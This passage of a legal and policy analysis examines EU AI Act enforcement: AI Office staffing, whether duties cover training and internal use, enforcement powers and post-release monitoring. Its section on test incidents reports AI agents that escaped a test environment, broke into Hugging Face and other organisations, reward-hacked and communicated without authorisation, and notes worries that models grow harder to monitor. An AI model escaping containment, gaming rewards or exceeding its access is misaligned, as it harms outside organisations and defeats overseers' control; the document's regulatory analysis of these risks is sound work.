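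The two figures may describe the same unit on different dates, or the 36 may include only people who evaluate models. Figures for the whole office also vary, and the European Commission's page about the office gives more than 125. The safety unit is much smaller than the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. The safety unit has about 40% of the recommended staff. The office's total of 140 isn't directly comparable with the proposed 200 because it includes people who promote AI research and robotics.

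Whether 40 people are enough depends on how many reports arrive. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties for models with systemic risk. Suppose ten companies each send five reports or updates a year, and half of the unit reads them full time. At 200 working days per person, the 20 readers would have a combined 80 working days for each report, enough for four people to study it for four weeks.

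So the office can probably read the Model Reports it receives, though it would often finish weeks after release. It would have more trouble if several companies released models in the same week, or if a serious incident took up the readers' time. The chairs warned that the compute threshold could capture hundreds of models. If the office received 300 reports a year, the same 20 readers could spend about 13 person-days on each.

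The chairs cared about the expertise of the AI Office's staff as much as how many it had. They wanted the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, hiring quickly and paying technical staff far more than governments usually do. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models, and launched a tool for whistleblowers. The tool may be particularly useful for checking Model Reports, because an employee may know about a failed test that the company left out.

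Even experts will struggle to compare reports from different companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test for biological risks. If one company reports that its model helps novices 20% more than a search engine, and another reports that its model matches half of the experts in a laboratory quiz, the office can't easily tell which model is more dangerous. GovAI also finds that companies test less consistently for the risks of "trusted access" programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. The cyber company used such a programme to make its release acceptable, so its report should cover what those customers can do and what would happen if someone stole one of their accounts.

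Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Martino Lena. The teams could see test results as they came in and ask about them before release, when a company can still easily change its plans. But they would need many of the same scarce experts, and the office would still have no right to make the company wait for its approval.

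## Do the duties cover training, testing and internal use?

Most of the Act's duties for models depend on a company placing a model on the market, but a model can do harm before then. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. Their arguments also matter for models that companies use internally but never release.

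### Two incidents during tests

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity abilities, they left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intruder was an agent, a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models powered it. Loss of control and cyber offence are both on the Code's list of compulsory risks, so signatories had promised to prevent this kind of harm.

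OpenAI and METR both published accounts of the incident in August. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says OpenAI acknowledged that models running with reduced safeguards had misbehaved in four ways, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and unauthorised communication. The commentary adds that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication during tests in May but let the training continue. If so, a rule requiring OpenAI to show that the risk was acceptable before continuing would have forced a decision about two months before the break-in.

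In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the Act leaves out

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines the two research exclusions in Article 2 of the Act. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's model for studying protein folding might qualify, but a model that a company means to sell would not, because research isn't its only purpose.

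Article 2(8) is broader. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its release, whether or not the purpose is scientific. Other EU laws still apply to these activities, and the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, such as the CV company's trial with real applicants. It probably does not include an unplanned break-in by an escaped agent, even though the agent acts in the real world.

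The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu combines this with the definitions of a provider and of placing on the market, both of which depend on supplying a model in the EU. Together, these definitions mean a company has no duties for a model it has not released, even if it already sells others.

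The European Commission also says, in its answers to common questions, that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

There are good reasons for such an exclusion. Most experiments never become products, and a developer can't fully describe the risks of a model it hasn't finished. An authority that had to supervise every training run would spend much of its time on harmless ones. But these reasons are weaker for a few very large training runs, especially when the developer already expects the model to be good at hacking.

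### The case for duties during training

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If the Act never applied before release, "development" could refer only to further work on models already released.

Two recitals support a broader reading. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate their models, "in particular" before the first release, and take appropriate measures throughout a model's life. Under Recital 115, they should report serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" and protect the model against cyberattacks throughout its life. However, recitals only help to interpret the law. The Court of Justice has long held that they can't override a law's articles, so these two can't override Article 2(8).

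In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from the start of the main training run, and to take more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines require technical documentation for each model "placed on the market", but omit those words when describing risk assessment. This suggests that the Commission expects risk assessment to begin before a model is on the market.

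The duty to notify the European Commission also begins before release, and sometimes before training. The Commission tells providers to notify it "when developing" a model with systemic risk. A defender of the exclusion could reply that this duty applies only to companies that plan to release the model, and that it sets no rules for how they train it.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to hold a company answerable for its earlier conduct only once it releases the model. On this reading, the AI Office could not intervene during training, but once the model was on the market the office could ask how the company had assessed the risks during training, and find a breach if the company had done nothing. A company would then have reason to be careful from the start, but only if it intended to release the model.

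The Commission may also be able to avoid the question in some cases. Its guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one main training run as a single model. If a model that escaped came from the same run as one already on sale, the Commission could argue that the company had placed it on the market before the test. Article 2(8) would then not apply, because it covers only activities before release. A company could object that customers had never had access to the version that escaped. A court might agree, since the guidelines are not binding.

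### What signatories promise before release

The *Code of Practice*, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer than the Act on this point. The first recital of its Safety and Security chapter covers development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". Its rule that a signatory must find the risks acceptable before proceeding also applies during development. This is a form of affirmative safety requirement inside the laboratory, where Wasil and colleagues also wanted one, although the developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

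But during training, Measure 1.2 requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations, at points the company chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing or when more people gain access to the model. These tests can be automatic and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The company must do a full assessment before release, or earlier if the light tests or other information show that one is needed.

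Suppose a signatory learns on 4 January that its next model will cross the compute threshold. It starts training in February and releases the model in October:

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office must receive |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission | An estimate of the computing |
| 1 February | The main training run starts | Nothing |
| 15 February | Last day to finalise the framework | The framework, within five business days |
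| 1 June | Training ends and staff start using the model | Nothing |
| 1 October | The company releases the model | The Model Report |

The office would know about the model for more than eight months before the company had to send any test results. For the last four of those months, staff could be using the finished model in their work. If the model broke into another firm's systems in July, the company would have to file a separate serious incident report, but the Model Report would still not be due until October. If the company cancelled the release in September, it would never have to send the Model Report.

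A voluntary code also can't widen the law it is based on. If a court decided that Article 2(8) excludes training and testing, the signatories would have promised more than the Act requires, and the AI Office might be unable to punish them for breaking that part of the promise. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have made no such promise.

### The dispute of October 2026

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal disagreement public on 14 October, after the AI Office had asked both companies for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought legislators had never foreseen agents escaping during tests, and called it "a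 bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official gave a different answer, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews also reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

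The official's position has the advantage of tying the duties to harm. If an AI agent breaks into a Paris company's systems, the company is harmed whether or not the developer was selling the agent at the time. But this rule is hard to find in the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with anything. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems when people use their output in the EU, but that rule concerns systems, not models. Recital 22 also describes the rule as covering output "intended to be used in the Union", and nobody intended the break-in.

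The rule would also make the developer's duties depend on who the victim was. If the same failure had harmed only a company with no business in the EU, the Act would not apply. Because the Act would become enforceable only after an escape, the prospect of a fine might make the developer more careful, but it would not have to show anyone beforehand that its test environment was secure.

The comparison with a virus supports a stricter rule than the one the official described. Under EU Directive 2009/41/EC, laboratories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms must assess the risks before they start, and they need an authority's prior consent for the most dangerous work. The law therefore requires evidence of containment in advance. The AI Act has no similar rule for testing a model that can hack.

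Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, it discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Constantin reports that Virkkunen, in her opening remarks, said the AI Office's first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The office was therefore already asking about conditions inside laboratories while lawyers disputed whether it had the power to act on what it learned.

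According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They feared that many incidents might go unreported, and had noticed that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. These are reasons for the law to cover tests, but a court would still have to decide whether the Act's wording allows it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies.

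### A model that never leaves the company

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing such a model, but the model could still escape or help build a more dangerous successor, employees could misuse it, and thieves could steal it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

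Recital 97 deals with internal use most directly, but its sentences are hard to reconcile. It says the duties for models apply once a company has placed a model on the market. They do not apply when the company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

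On a broad reading of "always", the duties would cover even a model that nobody outside the company can use. On a narrower reading, the duties still begin with release, and the word only stops companies from using the exemption for internal processes. Article 2(1) is also a problem for the broad reading, because it applies the duties for models to companies that place them on the EU market. A model that engineers use only at an office in San Francisco has no obvious connection with that market.

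The Commission's guidelines provide a connection in some cases. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to something the company offers to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The results for a model with systemic risk would be roughly as follows:

| What the company does with its unreleased model | Strict reading of Article 2(8) | The Commission official's position | Duties throughout the model's life |
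|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests it | No duties | No enforcement | Duties from the start of the main training run |
| Loses control of it in a test, and it harms customers in the EU | No duties | The Act is enforceable | Duties before and after the escape |
| Uses it only to do research for its next model | No duties | Probably no enforcement unless it escapes | Duties only if "always" includes models that never reach the market |
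| Uses it to decide which customers in the EU to ban | Duties if a court accepts that this counts as release | Probably enforceable, because the guidelines treat it as release | Duties |

Software development is a harder case. Suppose engineers use an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in the EU. The company could argue that the model is not essential, because its engineers could write the code themselves, though more slowly. The AI Office could reply that the company no longer has enough engineers to run the service without the model. The guidelines do not define "essential", and the answer could change as a company depends more on its models.

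A company could also keep a very large model internal and sell smaller models trained to imitate it. The company might have no duties for the large model because that model was never released, and the smaller ones might stay below the compute threshold. The Commission could designate a smaller model, or argue that the large one was essential for providing it, but the Commission would first have to notice the arrangement.

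Some of the arguments in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* rely on the rules for AI systems instead of those for models. For example, a company that uses its own system may count as putting it into service or deploying it. Either rule could cover internal use, but the company would have few duties for a coding assistant because it is not a high-risk system. If the company used the same assistant to sort job applications, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply, but these concern harm to applicants and would not require the company to show that the underlying model could not escape.

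If the strict reading is correct, a company that withholds a model it finds too dangerous to sell has fewer duties under the Act than one that sells a model it finds safe enough. The first company would not have to assess how its own staff use the model or protect the model from theft, even though withholding it may well be the responsible choice.

Signatories of the Code have promised more. Their frameworks must take into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the rule on acceptable risk covers use as well as release. The AI Office might also learn about an internal model when a signatory releases another one. The Model Report for the released model must describe how the signatory plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how the signatory's more advanced models may differ from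 current ones. But this description can be very general and need not include test results for the internal model.

The office is following the use of AI in AI research. At a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, it presented recent developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Some American states have begun to regulate what happens before release. Huxiu reports that California's SB 53 counts further training toward a model's total computing, and that an Illinois measure expressly covers development. These laws' main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model, but risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits cover part of the period before deployment. EU legislators could likewise make the duties for the most capable models begin with the main training run. They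 would also have to decide what gives the EU authority over a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California.

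## What can the AI Office order, and what must it prove first?

The AI Office can question the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and order the developer to take it off the EU market. It can act before an accident happens, but it generally needs stronger reasons for more severe measures. In most cases, a developer can keep selling a model until the office has shown sufficient reason to stop it.

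These powers legally belong to the Commission, so national authorities have to ask it to act. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office would normally use them in this order:

| Power | What must come first | What the office must show |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Nothing | Why it needs the information |
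| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or an investigation of systemic risks | Its purpose and reasons |
| Order compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | Nothing specific | That the order is necessary and appropriate |
| Order safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation | A "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Order restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Nothing specific | That the order is necessary and appropriate |
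| Fine the developer (Article 101) | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | An intentional or negligent breach |

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the office can ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The office doesn't have to suspect a breach first. The developer must produce the evidence, and the Commission can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This resembles an affirmative safety requirement, except that the model stays on the market while the office reviews the answers.

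The Commission can also fine a developer for not answering a request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In practice it seems to start more gently. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a developer doesn't answer the first request, the Commission sends a second one that threatens a fine.

A developer may be able to refuse some questions. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the Commission cannot force a company to admit a breach, although the company must hand over existing documents even if they incriminate it. The same principle would probably apply to the AI Office. If so, the office could demand the log of a failed safety test, but could not make the developer say whether it had neglected its duty to assess the risk.

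### Access to the model

The office can evaluate a model when a developer's answers are not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating the systemic risks of one of the most capable models. It must consult the AI Board first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

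The regulation gives the office much better access than a customer has. A decision requesting access can cover the model's parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on, as well as the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. The office can ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot obstruct the tests by slowing the model.

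The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer might read the test questions and train its model to pass them, and the AI Office would learn little from testing it again.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the 12 months before the evaluation, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. This flexibility is probably necessary, because many people who can test these models have worked with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

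Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. No article expressly grants this power, and a developer could argue that the AI Office's powers begin only when the duties they enforce begin to apply. The dispute over whether the Act covers testing and internal use therefore also affects what the office can inspect.

### Three kinds of order

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure where they are "necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply, though it cannot switch off a model itself.

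The Commission can order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. This power does not extend to Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a developer has neglected its risk assessment, the Commission therefore cannot use it to demand a better assessment and has to rely on its other powers.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act does not define this phrase. The Commission does not have to prove that harm will occur, but "substantiated" means that it needs evidence, and the risk must be large enough to matter across the EU.

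The evidence must also come from the office's own evaluation. Even if a developer admitted in its Model Report that its filters were failing, or outside researchers published a way around them, the office would apparently still have to test the model before ordering better filters.

Article 93 does not require an evaluation or a serious concern before the AI Office orders a developer to **restrict, withdraw or recall** a model. Read literally, the article makes it easier to order a model off the market than to order a better filter. A court would probably qualify this reading, because EU authorities must not use a severe measure where a milder one would work. The office would have to explain why safeguards were not enough, which would be hard without having tested the model. But the wording could help the office in an emergency.

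### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or a measure. If, during a dialogue about measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

A developer that settles this way can avoid a finding that it broke the law, and the office gets safeguards without having to prove a serious concern. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if it gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

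But settlements leave the law unclear. If every case ended in commitments, no court would decide what counts as a "serious and substantiated concern", or how far Article 55 requires a developer to reduce a risk. Other developers would have to guess the answers from whatever the Commission published about each settlement.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

The Act does not expressly assign the burden of proof in these proceedings. In competition law, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies, the Commission has to prove the breach, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. The same rule very likely applies to fines under the AI Act.

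But a company cannot defeat solid evidence just by suggesting another explanation. The Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on the door of a room where Commission inspectors had stored documents. E.ON argued that the seal might have been faulty. In *E.ON Energie v Commission* (C-89/11 P, 2012), the Court of Justice upheld the fine because the Commission's evidence was sufficient and E.ON had raised only a possibility. A developer whose model fails the office's tests could likewise have to show what was wrong with the tests.

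As with image generators, the burden of proof matters most when the results are close. The company in the earlier cyber example promised safeguards that stop at least 99% of experts' attempts to get help with an attack. If the office's experts made 1,000 attempts and 12 succeeded, the measured failure rate would be 1.2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 2.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. That range includes rates above and below the promised 1% limit, so neither the company nor the office could prove whether the promise had been kept.

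The model would therefore probably stay on the market while the office ran more tests. Developers that don't follow the Code of Practice are in a somewhat weaker position, because they must show that their own methods are adequate.

### How the Scientific Panel can start a case

The Act's Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". To send one under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

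Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel's members, at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must support an alert. Once the office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can therefore make the office consider a risk, but the office can close the alert without acting.

The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence. A rapporteur backed by a third of the members can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see the developer's answers, so the other members might have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence for it. The Commission also pays panel members only for tasks the office has requested,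 so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative do so unpaid.

### From an alert to a restriction order

Suppose that after the cyber company releases its model, researchers publish a trick that seems to get past its safeguards. The case could develop as follows in 2027:

| Date | What happens | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 34 panel members vote to send an alert | Nothing formal yet |
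| 15 March | The office accepts the alert, informs the AI Board and sends the company questions | Give its own account by the deadline, 5 April |
| 26 April | The company has replied that it has blocked the trick. The office is not convinced, consults the Board and demands access to the model | Object to the experts, or challenge the decision in court |
| 7 June | The experts finish testing. 140 of their 1,000 attempts have succeeded | Dispute the results or offer commitments |
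| 28 June | A structured dialogue fails, and the Commission announces that it plans to restrict the model | Comment within a period of at least ten working days |
| 19 July | The Commission orders the company to stop offering the model in the EU until the safeguards stop 99% of attempts | Challenge the order in court |

The right to comment comes from the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance, which Article 94 of the Act extends to model developers. The Commission must also state the exact grounds for its order and tell the company how to challenge it. If the company goes to court, it must still obey the order unless a judge suspends the order.

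With 14% of attempts succeeding, the office could easily show a serious concern about the safeguards. It would also have to show that the help attackers obtain creates a systemic risk, and that ordering better safeguards would not be enough. The company might reply that other models provide the same information, or that it could fix the problem in a week.

The process takes 20 weeks, and the model is on sale throughout. If users made 10,000 attempts a month at the experts' success rate, about 6,400 would succeed in that time. The company could end the case sooner by offering in June to switch off the hacking functions until it had repaired the safeguards.

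### Acting before the case is complete

The 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can also prevent a developer from making a model available. For this it needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

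In the cyber case, the Commission could have used this power in March. But the company might have answered that it had assessed the risk and tested its safeguards properly, and that failing to foresee a new trick does not breach Article 55. The Commission would then have faced a dangerous model but perhaps no apparent infringement. It could still have tried an ordinary restriction order, which doesn't require an apparent infringement.

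A developer might also challenge the power to order interim measures. The Commission created this power in an implementing regulation, but the articles that regulation is based on authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings and do not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the 2019 law allows urgent measures without a prior hearing, so the regulation only explains how it will use existing powers.

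### What a fine can achieve

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is about 11 days' turnover. If the cyber company had a turnover of €4 billion and ignored the restriction order, it could be fined up to €120 million.

The threat of a fine may not be enough to make a company comply if it expects a model to earn much more than the fine, or fears losing customers to a competitor. But a fine would also damage the company's reputation, and the company would still have to follow the order. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers another reason to sign the Code.

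Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The company also gets the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. In general, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can see the full file. These rules protect the secrets of competitors and whistleblowers, but the engineers who know the model best may not see all the evidence against the company.

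The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The period restarts each time the Commission takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting information, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission could still fine a developer for a poor risk assessment long after the model had become obsolete.

### Recalling a model that anyone can download

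A developer can recall a model that runs only on its own servers by blocking access from the EU, but it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. The Act's definition of a recall does not solve this problem. It covers AI systems, not models, and describes a recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it.

A recall order could still require a developer to remove the model's files from its website, ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, and warn companies known to use the model. Businesses would have good reason to stop using it, and authorities could take action against products built on it. If the order came within hours of release, it might also keep the number of copies small.

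A recall would do much less against deliberate misuse. If 50,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them deleted it when asked, 500 copies would remain, and the people who kept them would probably include most of those who wanted to misuse the model. They could also share the files from servers outside the EU. A developer could argue that a recall that cannot achieve its purpose is not "appropriate" under Article 93.

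The office therefore has to act before an open model is released if it wants to prevent misuse. The interim power might allow this, but the Commission would need evidence of an infringement, and under the Code the developer may wait until release day to send its test results.

### What the office has done so far

By early December 2026, the AI Office had publicly used only the first of these powers, requesting information. It sent its first requests in late August. It asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety and security questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or by AI, outside evaluators' access, and how developers monitor the use of their models after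 release.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen said in August that some developers had not received a request because the AI Office was already in close dialogue with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that both companies had received requests, as had several Chinese firms. Stanciuc dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, so the two companies may not have been part of the first round.

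The office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. In November it asked for more information. According to Uuk, the request covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes the companies had made to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

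On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Virkkunen has also said that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Virkkunen's position is close to affirmative safety, but it lets the company judge how dangerous its system is.

By early December, no evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 had become public. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated its access to Anthropic's model without a formal decision. In an open letter, The Future Society, other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every available power, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to get better at verifying what developers report about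 their computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. The proceedings could lead to a fine, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applied to the tests.

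The Commission's power to fine developers began only on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for something it did before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure had continued past 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

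## Can monitoring after release make up for light checks before it?

EU authorities can use most of their powers over a dangerous AI product only once it is on sale. A defender of the Act could argue that the light checks before release are acceptable because mistakes will be found and corrected afterwards. After release, a provider has to monitor how its product behaves, report serious harm within days, and repair or withdraw anything faulty. If it doesn't, an authority can force it to.

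Real use reveals faults that tests miss. The company with the CV-screening tool tested it on 2,000 old applications, but employers will run many times that number through it every year. Recital 155 of the Act also describes monitoring as key to dealing with systems that keep learning after release, whose risks can change. Even demanding checks before release can miss risks. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, about five years after regulators approved it, because a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

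Medicines, however, are checked both before and after release. Monitoring can replace a check before release only if somebody notices the harm and reports it promptly, and the provider can undo it or at least stop it before it does much damage.

### What a provider has to watch for

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must set out how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for systems listed in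 Annex III begin to apply.

The provider depends on its customers for much of the data, but Article 72 does not oblige them to share everything the provider needs. Police forces can withhold sensitive operational data, so the provider of a face-recognition system may never learn how often it led officers to the wrong person.

The CV company has a harder problem, because employers can tell it how well the people they hired are doing, but nobody finds out how the applicants its tool rejected would have done. To measure wrongful rejections, it has to persuade some employers to have recruiters read a random sample of applications, without seeing the tool's decisions, and mark the qualified ones.

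Suppose the job market changes and the tool starts to reject 13% of qualified women instead of 10%, while the rate for men stays at 8%. The gap is now 5 percentage points, above the company's own limit of 3. If the recruiters' samples contain 300 qualified applicants of each sex a month, the company needs about six months of data before a measured gap of 5 points is clearly above its limit at the usual 95% confidence level. If the tool screens 50,000 qualified women a year, by then it will have wrongly rejected about 750 more of them than it would have at the old rate.

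A competitor that had set its limit at 6 points would collect the same data and find nothing to correct. Under Article 72, providers monitor whether a system still meets the Act's requirements. Where a provider has set its own numerical limits for those requirements, it checks the system against the same limits after release, even if they are too lax.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces:

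- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A fault that almost killed someone is therefore not a serious incident. A power cut that engineers fix the same evening also doesn't count, unless it causes one of the other harms.

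The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. A provider that fails to report risks the same fines as for breaching its other main duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

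These deadlines are short, but making them stricter would help very little because they start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. If the CV company reported on the fifteenth day and then took three weeks to repair its tool, those five weeks would add about 150 wrongful rejections to the 750 that occurred before it noticed.

The company might also decide it has nothing to report. Before reporting, it would have to conclude that a 5-point gap breaches discrimination law, which lawyers could dispute for years. A rejected woman can complain to the authority if she has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. She can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but she could not detect a pattern across thousands of rejections from the explanation of her own.

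After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has told the authorities. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the scheme as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns. An authority could notice such a pattern from reports about several similar hiring tools, but only after the applicants in the first few reports had been harmed.

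Some incidents are reported under other laws or to other bodies. If the lung-scan software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based.

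### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling a system

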